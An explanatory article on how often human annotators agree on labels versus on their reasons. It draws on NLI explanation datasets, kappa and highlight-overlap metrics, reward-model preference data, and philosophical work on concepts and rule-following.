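# Label agreement and rationale agreement among human annotators

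## What do annotators' labels and reasons record, and why compare them?

Annotators are people who assign labels to items such as texts, images or AI outputs, usually so that a program can learn from the labels or be tested against them. Label agreement is how often annotators choose the same label for the same item. Rationale agreement is how closely their reasons match. Researchers have routinely measured label agreement for decades but have only recently begun to collect reasons with similar regularity. The two kinds of agreement can differ because annotators can choose the same label for different reasons.

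In natural language inference (NLI), for example, annotators read one text, the premise, and judge whether a second, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked annotators to explain the labels they chose. In one item, the premise is a transcript of somebody complaining about winter, when everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction. One wrote that the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. The other wrote that the speaker hates winter because the foliage is dead, and so probably loves summer, when everything is alive.

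Jiang and colleagues trace the difference to an assumption about reference. The annotator who objected to the wrong season assumed that both texts were about the same season, which makes the hypothesis false. The annotator who wrote about foliage didn't assume this and inferred contradiction from a guess about the speaker's tastes. If the hypothesis were "I love summer" instead, the wrong-season reason would still support contradiction, but the foliage reason would support entailment, so the two annotators would presumably choose different labels. Their reasons help predict this disagreement, while their matching labels on the original item do not.

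### Labels, highlights and explanations

*It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) outlines the standard annotation procedure, which requires items, guidelines that describe what to look for, a scheme that fixes the permitted labels, and annotators. A label is therefore a choice from a set of options that somebody else wrote. When several annotators have labeled an item, the project usually reduces their labels to one, most simply by majority vote, and treats the result as the "gold standard" or "ground truth." Programs learn from these answers, and researchers score programs against them. Often there is no vote because only one annotator has labeled the item. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) described it as standard practice for the vast majority of examples, often more than 90 percent, to be seen by only one annotator each, with a small overlap for measuring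 agreement.

A rationale is the reason an annotator gives for a label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations and identifies two main forms, highlights and free-text explanations, along with a more rigid type built from things like chains of facts. A highlight is the set of words in the item that the annotator marks as supporting the label. A free-text explanation is a reason in the annotator's own words. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is that a white race dog runs on the track, and the hypothesis is that the dog runs around his yard. The label is contradiction, and the free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A highlight could not express this reason, because the fact about yards appears in neither sentence.

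Highlights show which words annotators focused on, but not how they interpreted them. *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts the explanations people give in NLI into eight categories, has an example in which two annotators highlight the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top." One explains that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that one does not wear a tank top in Alaska. Annotators can also highlight different words and give essentially the same explanation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses "rationale" to mean only the highlighted snippets, so a figure for rationale agreement may measure only how much the highlighted words overlap.

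### Reasons for one's own label and for someone else's

The largest collection of NLI explanations, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), records how crowd workers justified labels they were given, not why anyone chose those labels. It added explanations to an existing corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the pair's existing label. They highlighted the words they considered essential to that label, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. A worker who would have called a pair neutral still had to argue for contradiction if that was the existing label.

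Some of these pairs have three explanations from different workers, and the explanations often differ, so one label can have several defensible justifications. The workers did not pick the label themselves, so these differences do not show that people who would pick it disagree about why it applies.

Jiang and colleagues built their dataset, LiveNLI, to close this gap. At least ten people labeled each of its 122 items and explained their own labels. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 items and write one sentence explaining each label they chose, which produced 1,933 explanations. Both groups call such explanations "ecologically valid," meaning that the person who chose the label also explained it.

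*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) goes further and describes the VariErr explanations as capturing reasoning at the time of labeling rather than rationalization after the fact. That is a little generous. A reason an annotator writes moments after choosing a label is better evidence of why they chose it than a stranger's reason would be, but it is still a self-report, and people can be wrong about why they did something.

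### Four patterns of agreement

Two annotators can give the same label or different labels, and they can give the same reason or different reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, discuss one item on which all four combinations turn up. The premise concerns an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches were not realistic. Four LiveNLI annotators, lettered A to D here, responded as follows:

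- A chose neutral, because the text gives no information on whether the hunches were plausible.
- B chose contradiction, because someone planning to write on a topic likely knows enough to have informed opinions.
- C chose contradiction, because the author gave evidence for the hunches.
- D chose contradiction, because the text did not state that the hunches were unrealistic.

A trained coder then sorted the explanations into the *LiTEx* categories. The coder put A and D in "absence of mention," since both point to something the text leaves out, and B and C in "inferential knowledge," which covers reasoning from how the world usually works.

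| | Same category of reason | Different category of reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | B and C: both chose contradiction, both from background knowledge | C and D: both chose contradiction, C from background knowledge, D from what the text omits |
| **Different label** | A and D: both point to an omission, but A chose neutral and D contradiction | A and C: A chose neutral because of an omission, C chose contradiction from background knowledge |

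Four annotators make six pairs. Three pairs agree on the label and three disagree, and in each group exactly one pair shares a category of reason. A dataset that holds only labels can place a pair in a row of the table but not in a column. It therefore treats B and C, who share a label and a category of reason, the same as C and D, who share only the label. Researchers call different reasons for the same label on the same item "within-label variation". The dataset also treats A and D the same as A and C, although A and D noticed the same omission and differ over what follows from it. D may have misapplied the task, since "the text doesn't say" is the standard reason for choosing neutral.

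The columns depend more than the rows on how broadly the categories are drawn. B reasons from what authors in general tend to know, and C from evidence this particular author offered. Most people would call those different reasons, and they match here only because the category is broad. A finer scheme would move the pair to the right-hand column. Labels have less of this problem because annotators choose them from a fixed list, so what counts as the same answer is decided in advance.

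### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of label agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators match. The trouble is that people who label at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label comments "toxic" or "not toxic," each using the two labels equally often, and they agree on 80% of the comments. By chance, they would both choose "toxic" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of comments and both choose "not toxic" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

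The correction depends heavily on how common each label is. If both annotators label 90% of comments "not toxic," they would agree on 82% of comments by chance (0.81 + 0.01), so the same 80% agreement now gives a kappa slightly below zero.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found kappas between 0.31 and 0.41 for different pairs of annotators on the VariErr data. This agreement is modest, but the items came from a pool in which every item had already received more than one label, so the kappas shouldn't be taken as typical of NLI.

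Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing labels. When researchers apply any of these coefficients to labels, the calculation doesn't include reasons, so two annotators with a kappa of 1 could fall anywhere in the top row of the table.

### From majority vote to perspectivism

Majority voting is based on the idea that each item has one correct label and that annotators who miss it have made a mistake. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty called this idea the first of seven "myths" about annotation. Their evidence came largely from medical sentences in which annotators had to name the relation between two terms. All the annotators agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses "treats." They split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence about the wartime use of DDT against the insects that carry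 typhus when antibiotics were scarce. This split is informative because the sentence is vague about how antibiotics relate to typhus. Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because the rules pushed annotators into choices they might not have thought valid.

The claim that some sentences support more than one reading is enough to explain Aroyo and Welty's examples, without their stronger conclusion that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative.

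In 2020, Basile made a narrower argument about subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. When annotators disagree because their opinions differ, Basile argued, all of them are correct, and researchers should publish every annotation, not just the majority's answer. Basile also simulated ten annotators from two backgrounds labeling 1,000 items. As the task became more subjective, the accuracy of a program trained on majority labels became a poorer guide to the task's difficulty. Training and testing a separate program on each annotator's labels largely restored the link between accuracy and difficulty. Basile built the two groups into the simulation, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is in real data.

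In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The term excludes errors such as slips of attention. Telling errors from plausible variation takes work, and errors are not rare. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed annotators their own labels and explanations again, anonymously and at least a month later, the annotators did not endorse about 11% of them.

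Perspectivism is the view that datasets should keep annotators' differing judgments instead of merging them into one answer. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) traces the framework to a 2021 paper by Basile and colleagues. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes weak perspectivists, who collect many labels per item but may still reduce them to one, from strong perspectivists, who use all the labels in training or testing.

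One argument against relying on majority labels is that they can represent very few annotators. In one emotion-recognition study that Cabitza and colleagues cite, raters on average matched the majority less than half the time. Their other example is weaker. None of the 13 radiologists who read 427 images matched the majority on more than 89% of cases, but many people would consider that decent representation. Reliance on consensus has continued despite the criticism, and Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), reviewing research from 2020 to 2025, describe a "consensus trap" in how projects handle annotation.

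Most of this debate concerns the rows of the table. Keeping every label prevents A's lone neutral vote on the hunches from being outvoted by B, C and D, but it still leaves B, C and D as three identical entries. Because two annotators can assign the same label for different reasons, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, treat the written explanation as the annotator's perspective and train a program to predict it along with the label.

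### Human feedback as annotation

People who rate the answers of AI systems are annotators too. A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, so the label records only that choice. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The standard formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer x to answer y at σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Finally, developers train the AI system to produce answers that score well, including on prompts no rater has seen.

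Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs. Chen and colleagues used one of these to imitate individual VariErr annotators, with the target annotator's label and explanation as the preferred response and another annotator's as the rejected one. They paired responses that had the same label, so that the program had to learn mainly from the explanations. Ordinary comparison data don't include explanations, so if one rater prefers an answer because it is shorter and another because it is more accurate, the reward model receives the same training example twice.

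## Can two people agree on every label and still hold different concepts?

Raters who prefer the same answer for different reasons may or may not share a concept of a good answer. As a simpler case, suppose two raters, Ruth and Ivan, read ten statements by used-car dealers and label all ten "deceptive." Ruth chooses the label each time because the statement is false, and Ivan because the dealer meant to mislead the buyer. Both reasons fit all ten statements because each was a deliberate lie, such as a claim that a car had never been in an accident when the dealer knew it had.

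### Extension and intension

A concept's extension is the set of cases to which a person applies it, and its intension is the set of features that the person takes to make something fall under it. *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, by the psychologist Hampton, gives the example of sport, whose extension includes football and tennis and whose intension includes being competitive and requiring training. Ruth and Ivan's extensions match in every case checked so far, but the features they cite differ.

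Philosophers often use "extension" to mean the things a word is actually true of, regardless of what any one speaker thinks. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* defines a whale as a kind of fish, so his personal extension of "fish" includes whales, even though the extension of the word itself, as biologists now use it, does not. *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle* (Hampton, 2015) describes three useful ways to talk about what a concept means: by the things it refers to, by a community's use of a word, or by the information in one person's mind.

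Depending on which of these a theorist has in mind, two people might share a concept when:

- they give the same verdicts on the cases they have seen;
- they would give the same verdicts on all possible cases;
- they have the same reasons for their verdicts;
- they defer to the same public standard, such as a dictionary, an expert or a set of guidelines.

If the first test were enough, Ruth and Ivan would share a concept. Under the other three tests, people can agree on every label so far and still hold different concepts.

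### Same verdicts

Ruth and Ivan could still disagree on an eleventh statement. A buyer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident. The dealer, who bought it after a serious crash, answers, "I've driven it for two years without a scratch." This is true, and the dealer says it to keep the buyer from asking about earlier years. Ivan will label the statement "deceptive," but Ruth will label it "not deceptive" if she counts a statement as deceptive only when it is false.

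They would also split, the other way round, over a dealer who sincerely repeats a mistake in the car's records.

| | Dealer meant to mislead | Dealer did not mean to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **False statement** | Both choose "deceptive" (the original ten) | Ruth chooses "deceptive," Ivan does not |
| **True statement** | Ivan chooses "deceptive," Ruth does not | Both choose "not deceptive" |

The original ten statements all belong in the top left cell. Adding honest, true statements to the batch would fill the bottom right cell, where Ruth and Ivan also agree. They could label thousands of lies and honest truths with a Cohen's kappa of 1 and never see a statement they would label differently.

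Many different rules can fit the same labels. With two yes-or-no features, there are four kinds of statement and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for labeling them. Ruth and Ivan agree on two of the four kinds, and four rules fit those labels: a statement is deceptive if it is false, if the speaker meant to mislead, if both conditions hold, or if at least one does. With ten features, there are 1,024 kinds of item. If two annotators agreed on 1,000 of them, the other 24 could still be labeled in 2²⁴ ways, so about 16.8 million rules would fit.

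Most of those rules would be so bizarre that nobody would follow them. But in Ruth and Ivan's case, a sensible person might use either rule, "it's false" or "they meant to mislead."

The second test, agreement on all possible cases, would reveal the difference between them, but nobody can run it in full, and its result depends on which cases count as possible. If one person calls a triangle "regular" because its sides are equal and another because its angles are equal, they will agree on every possible triangle, since each feature guarantees the other. If they apply the same criteria to four-sided shapes, they will disagree about a rhombus that isn't a square, because its sides are equal but its angles are not. A theorist who cares only about verdicts on triangles will say that the two people share a concept, while one who cares about reasons will say that they don't.

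### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* turned this kind of gap into a general puzzle about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument, which begins like this:

1. Someone has only ever added numbers below 57. (Any number would do, since everyone has some largest number they have dealt with.)
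2. Define a function called "quus," which gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.
3. Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as it fits plus.
4. For 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.
5. The person's past answers therefore do not settle whether "125" or "5" is the answer that accords with what they meant by "+."

Kripke's skeptic compares a person's present use of a word with their past use, but the argument also applies to two people. If one of them adds and the other "quadds," they have agreed on every sum so far and will disagree on the next one. The argument works outside arithmetic too. Verheggen recounts Kripke's example of the "tabair" in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. A tabair is any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair that is there. Someone who has never been to Paris has used the word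 "table" in a way that fits "tabair" perfectly.

A natural objection is that people learn a general rule for adding, not a list of sums. Perhaps the rule is to count out two piles and then count them together. But the skeptic can reinterpret this rule too, by supposing that "count" has always meant something that differs from ordinary counting when the piles are large. Another reply is that the person would have answered "125" if asked. The skeptic responds that people are disposed to add only numbers small enough for them to handle, and redefines quus so that it differs from plus beyond that range. Kripke considers several more replies, including that addition is simpler, and argues that they all fail.

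The skeptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by anything. Kripke called that conclusion "insane and intolerable," and philosophers have spent four decades looking for the mistake. The argument through step 5 is enough to understand what matching labels establish. It shows that any finite set of agreed cases fits several rules, and that these rules give different verdicts on some new case. Philosophers disagree about whether something besides past verdicts picks out one of the rules.

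James Shaw, in the collection that Verheggen edited, recently proposed that a person meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of their past answers. This seems a good reason to dismiss quus, which has an arbitrary break at 57. But it doesn't help with the used-car dealers, because "false" and "meant to mislead" have no such break and both continue the ten verdicts equally smoothly.

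Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact inside the speaker's head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that we can judge that someone means green by "green" if we observe that her use of the word agrees with ours. On this approach, agreement on labels justifies treating two people as sharing a concept, but further cases can undo that justification. Ruth and Ivan could fairly credit each other with the same concept of deception after ten statements, then have grounds to withdraw that judgment after the eleventh.

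### Agreement in definitions and in judgments

Kripke's puzzle grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which has a more everyday example. A teacher trains a pupil to continue number series and tests the pupil up to 1,000. When asked to keep adding 2 past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, and the pupil sincerely replies, "But I went on in the same way." Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because the pupil got all of those right.

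Wittgenstein also remarks that people must agree in judgments as well as in definitions for language to be a means of communication. He compares this with measurement, where what people call "measuring" depends partly on their getting reasonably constant results. If two people gave identical definitions of a meter but regularly read different lengths off the same table, it would be odd to say that they shared a practice of measuring. Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, makes the point with Wittgenstein's shopkeeper, who has to fill an order for five red apples. Besides knowing what each word stands for, the shopkeeper has to use the words as the customer does, by finding the right bin, matching the color and counting to five.

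Suppose Ruth and Ivan both accept a project's guidelines, which define a deceptive statement as one whose speaker meant to mislead. They could still disagree about whether a dealer who calls every car on the lot "a beauty" means to mislead or is just using sales talk that no buyer is expected to believe. The guidelines could add a definition of "mislead," but the annotators would then have to apply that definition too. Wittgenstein thought that a person's reasons for following a rule in a particular way soon run out, and the person then simply acts. If he is right, no set of reasons, however detailed, can replace agreement on actual cases.

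The remark gives a necessary condition for communication. People can meet it on a sample of cases without sharing a concept, as the pupil and the teacher did when their judgments agreed up to 1,000.

### Same reasons

Requiring two people to have exactly the same reasons is too strict a test of whether they share a concept, even though it seems better than counting matching labels. Hampton's 2015 chapter gives the example of Joanna, a zookeeper who believes snakes are dry to the touch, and Katy, who believes they are slimy. If everything a person believes about snakes is part of that person's concept of a snake, Joanna and Katy have different concepts. They then can't disagree about snakes, because each is talking about something else. That seems wrong, since Katy could touch a snake and find out she was mistaken.

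The philosopher Georges Rey proposed avoiding this result by separating a concept from a person's "conception" of it, meaning the beliefs that the person associates with it. On this view, Joanna and Katy share the concept of a snake but hold different conceptions of it. The separation is helpful but hard to carry out, because it requires distinguishing features that define a concept from features that merely happen to go with it. Hampton reports that psychologists have found no good way to do this from people's responses. For example, people asked about birds mention having two legs and flying equally often and rate them equally important, even though all species of birds have two legs and only some fly.

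A second difficulty with comparing reasons is that a reason for a verdict is seldom a complete rule. Ruth said that ten statements were deceptive because they were false, but she never said that *only* false statements are deceptive. Many concepts have several sufficient conditions. If a country grants citizenship both to people born on its soil and to the children of its citizens, one official may classify a woman as a citizen because of where she was born and another because of who her parents are. Their different reasons don't show that they have different concepts of citizenship. Similarly, falsehood and the intention to mislead might both belong to a single concept of deception, with Ruth mentioning one and Ivan the other.

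A model that Hampton describes makes this reply more exact. In it, people represent a concept as a set of weighted features, and an item belongs if the weights of its features add up to at least a threshold. Suppose falsehood and the intention to mislead each have a weight of 1. The ten lies score 2, and the statement about driving for two years without a scratch scores 1. If Ruth and Ivan both have a threshold of 1, either feature is enough, and each may have reported the one that came to mind first.

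This reply can maintain that Ruth and Ivan share a concept despite their different reasons only by predicting that their labels will continue to match. If Ruth has a threshold of 1, she will label the eleventh statement "deceptive", as Ivan does, even though it is true. If she doesn't label it that way, the two of them did not share this concept.

The model also shows that matching reasons can mislead. Imagine two other raters who both explain every one of the ten labels by writing, "It's false, and the dealer meant to fool the buyer." They weigh the two features equally, but one has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 2. These raters agree on all ten labels and all ten reasons, and they split on the eleventh statement. Their explanations list the features they noticed and leave out how much was enough. (Whether the features that people cite predict how they sort cases is a separate,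 experimental question, and the results are mixed.)

### Deferring to the same standard

Tyler Burge and Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that people can share a concept even when their beliefs differ greatly. Burge made the argument in three steps in *Individualism and the mental* (1979).

The first describes a patient with many true beliefs about arthritis, including that it has been present for years, that it hurts more in the wrists and fingers than in the ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. The patient also believes that it has spread to the thigh. A doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with the thigh.

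In the second step, Burge imagines the same patient, with the same body, history and sensations, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the thigh. In the third step, Burge argues that the word does not mean arthritis in that community, so the patient there has no beliefs about arthritis. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word. Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on the person's community.

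The real patient accepted that the doctor was right about what they had both been discussing, rather than replying, "I use 'arthritis' to include thighs." So it makes sense to say that they shared a concept and that the patient was mistaken about it.

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argued that every linguistic community has some words whose criteria only some members know, an arrangement Putnam called the division of linguistic labor. Putnam's own ideas of an elm and a beech were identical, yet "elm" and "beech" apply to different trees. The Sacramento State course handout *Putnam* lists these two facts as the premises of an argument that intension does not determine extension. A speaker who can't tell the trees apart can still talk about elms by relying on experts who can.

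The argument also implies that matching labels and reasons do not guarantee shared concepts. Until they visited the doctor, Burge's two patients would have applied "arthritis" to the same parts of the body and explained themselves in the same words. By Burge's account they still had different concepts, because a different community would correct each one's mistakes.

Suppose the project's guidelines count a true statement as deceptive when the speaker means to mislead. If Ruth reads them and decides that she got the eleventh statement wrong, then she, like the patient, had the right concept and a mistaken belief about it. If she insists that no true statement can be deceptive, regardless of the guidelines, she isn't deferring to them, and this reason for saying that she and Ivan share a concept no longer applies. It may also be unclear whom she should defer to. Botanists can settle which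 trees are elms, but a dictionary, a consumer-protection lawyer and the project's guidelines could all define "deceptive" differently.

Deference determines which label is correct, but even where the standard is clear, a person may still choose a different one. The doctor and the patient agreed about the wrists, fingers and ankles but disagreed about the thigh, where the patient would have kept applying the word "arthritis" if the doctor hadn't corrected the mistake. Burge and Putnam can therefore accept all of the underdetermination argument's claims about new cases. They deny only that a wrong verdict on a new case proves that the speaker had a different concept.

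Not everyone accepts the argument. Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, notes that Donald Davidson criticized Burge for claiming that social usage can determine the contents of a person's thoughts. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, contends that the example does not come close to showing what its supporters claim. The dispute matters less to someone collecting labels than it may seem, because the patient would have labeled the thigh the same way with either the doctor's concept and a false belief or a private concept of arthritis.

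### Incompletely theorized agreements

Courts routinely have to reach agreement among people whose reasons differ. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) calls agreement on an outcome without agreement on the principles behind it "incompletely theorized agreement" and considers it valuable in law. For instance, people may agree that the law should protect endangered species because they believe in obligations to nature as such, care about ecological stability, or hope that obscure species will provide medicines.

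They could all support the same statute. But if the next species considered were a cave beetle with no ecological role or medical potential, only those who believe we have obligations to nature would still have their original reason to protect it.

Sunstein also gives examples of more durable agreement. People can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to a defendant named Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. In the agreements that interest Sunstein most, people accept both the result and a low-level rule that accounts for it, and disagree only about what justifies the rule. Everyone who judges Jones would cite the speed limit, so they will agree again when another driver does 75 on the same road, whatever they think punishment is for. Ruth and Ivan share no such rule and differ in their low-level reasons, so their agreement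 is less likely to survive a new case.

People can also agree on a principle and disagree about cases. They know that murder is wrong, as Sunstein observes, but they disagree about abortion. Legislators who could not settle the details have passed laws requiring that regulations be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety," leaving officials to work out later what those words demand. Such agreements are incompletely theorized too, in the sense that nobody has specified what they require. (There are mixtures as well. People may accept that government cannot discriminate by race while disagreeing both about why and about whether affirmative action is allowed.)

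When annotators accept a vague instruction but apply it differently, their label agreement falls, and the project's managers can see that something is wrong. Label agreement is high, however, when annotators reach the same verdicts from different principles, which researchers on human judgment call false agreement. Ruth and Ivan could be in both situations at once. If told only to "flag deceptive statements," they would accept the instruction, agree on all ten lies and disagree about the dealer who had driven two years without a scratch.

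## How is agreement on reasons measured?

Ruth and Ivan gave all ten lies the same label, so only their rationales could show that they were following different rules. Rationales are harder to compare than labels from a fixed list, which either match or don't. Two highlights can partly overlap, and two explanations can make the same point in different words. Researchers have to decide what counts as a match, and their decision can greatly change the measured rationale agreement.

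### Overlap between highlights

Suppose one of the lies was "This car has never been in an accident, and I would happily sell it to my own mother this afternoon." The statement has 20 words. Ruth highlights five of them, "never been in an accident," because that is the false part. Ivan highlights four words, "never," "an," "accident" and "mother." He thinks the dealer mentioned his mother to win the buyer's trust. Three words appear in both highlights.

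Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words that both annotators marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked:

IoU = 3 / 6 = 0.5

Token F1 combines two proportions. (A token is a unit of text, here a word.) Ivan marked 3 of Ruth's 5 words, or 0.6, and Ruth marked 3 of Ivan's 4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of these proportions, which works out to twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two highlights:

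F1 = (2 × 3) / (5 + 4) = 0.67

For token-level kappa, researchers treat every word as an item with two possible labels, marked and unmarked. Ruth and Ivan agree on 17 of the 20 words, the 3 they both marked and the 14 they both left alone, so their observed agreement is 0.85. By chance, they would both mark a given word 5% of the time (5/20 × 4/20) and both skip it 60% of the time (15/20 × 16/20), so chance agreement is 0.65:

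kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

F1 is higher than IoU because it counts the shared words a second time in both the numerator and the denominator, turning 3/6 into 6/9. For any single pair of highlights, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so ranking pairs by either measure gives the same order. Kappa differs from both because it includes the 14 words that neither annotator marked and then subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

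Label and rationale agreement scores can't be compared directly when they use different metrics. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) describes a collection of news articles in which two annotators looked for signs of forced labor. Label agreement was 0.81, measured as F1, and rationale agreement was 0.73, measured as IoU. An IoU of 0.73 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84, so the lower rationale score does not mean that the annotators agreed less on reasons than on labels.

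A fourth measure, IoU-F1, turns each comparison into a pass or a fail. DeYoung and colleagues compared programs' highlights with people's and thought that requiring an exact match was too strict. They counted a highlighted passage as a match if its IoU with a human passage was more than 0.5, then calculated F1 from the matches. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, passed items with an IoU of 0.5 or more and used the share of items that passed as the score. Ruth and Ivan's highlights have an IoU of exactly 0.5, so a batch of ten such items would score 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

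Some researchers count only exact matches. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes a version of F1 that gives credit only when two annotators mark a passage with the same beginning and end. It is common in tasks such as marking names in a text. Ruth and Ivan would score zero on this measure.

### Short highlights, long highlights and long texts

The lengths of the text and the highlights affect these measures differently. The top row of this table is the dealer's statement, and the other rows differ from it in one or more numbers.

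| Words in text | Ruth marks | Ivan marks | Both mark | F1 | IoU | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

If the text gets longer but the highlights stay the same, kappa changes and F1 does not. Two people who each mark about four words in an 8-word sentence will often mark some of the same words by chance. If they each mark that many in a 200-word text, they will rarely overlap by chance, so kappa comes close to F1.

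When Ivan marks ten words that include all five of Ruth's, F1 and IoU are the same as for the dealer's statement, even though the only difference here is that Ivan marked extra words. The two proportions behind F1 would show this, because he marked all of her words and she marked half of his, but researchers often report only the combined figure.

The bottom row shows that annotators can get a high F1 by chance. Two people who each mark 16 of 20 words at random will share about 13, which gives an F1 of 0.81 and a kappa near zero. In general, if both annotators mark a proportion *p* of the words at random, their F1 will be about *p*. Jakobsen and colleagues collected highlights that covered between 30% and 33% of the words on average, so random highlights of that length would have an F1 of roughly 0.3. Brandl and Eberle chose kappa over F1 for this reason.

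When highlights are very short, disagreeing on one word lowers F1 a lot. Two annotators who each mark three words and agree on two have an F1 of 0.67, while two who each mark 15 and agree on 14 have an F1 of 0.93.

The length of a rationale depends partly on what annotators are asked to mark. Jakobsen and colleagues asked annotators of movie and customer reviews to mark every word that showed evidence for their label, but asked annotators of common-sense questions to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish *sufficient* rationales, which contain enough evidence to justify the label, from *comprehensive* ones, which contain all of it. If a review has three sentences that would each justify a negative label, two annotators asked for sufficient evidence can mark different sentences and have an F1 of 0 without disagreeing about anything.

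### What counts as a high score?

Researchers describe kappas on labels using rough conventions, with words like "fair" and "substantial." According to James, no such scale exists for overlap between highlighted passages, because scores depend so much on the task and on the size of the units that people mark. A highlight score is more useful for comparing similar tasks than for grading agreement on a single task.

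*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reports a low score for legal cases. Two experts read 40 cases averaging 2,764 words and marked the facts that mattered for particular legal articles. Common words such as "the" counted as unmarked so that they wouldn't inflate the score. The mean kappa over 76 pairings of a case and an article was 0.24, and the highest was 0.56. One expert marked 485 words per pairing on average and the other 373, but they disagreed mostly because they marked different passages. If the longer highlights had contained all of the shorter ones, kappa would have been about 0.85.

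DeYoung and colleagues report much higher scores, with mean kappas from 0.62 to 0.85 for six datasets. In most of their datasets, however, people marked whole sentences. When two people pick the same 25-word sentence, they make one matching decision, but token-level kappa counts it as 25.

For three of the six datasets, including e-SNLI, the figures also compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own vote. This inflates agreement. If three annotators flipped a coin for every word, each would be outvoted only when the other two both differed from them, which would happen a quarter of the time. Each would therefore match the majority on 75% of words. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa with the majority would be 0.5.

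Agreement scores may also not be comparable when annotators follow different procedures. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement on highlights, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.84 for movie reviews, 0.64 for judgments of grammar and 0.46 for hate speech, and attributes the order to how subjective the tasks are. Subjectivity may be part of the reason, but the procedures also differed. The hate-speech annotators worked from scratch, while for the reviews and the grammar judgments, two people checked highlights that a language model had already proposed, and people who start from the same draft tend to produce similar results.

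Kappa can also take into account whether a highlight is evidence for or against a claim. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark passages from Wikipedia as supporting or refuting claims about the climate, so each word could be supporting, refuting or unmarked. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36.

### Comparing explanations as text

The crudest way to compare free-text explanations is to count shared words. In one item that Hong and colleagues discuss, the premise and hypothesis give different telephone numbers for a Henry R. Wray. One annotator explained the contradiction as "wrong phone numbers", and another wrote that the number of Henry R. Wray mentioned in the statement is wrong. Both plainly give the same reason, but their word-level F1 is only 0.13 because the only word they share is "wrong".

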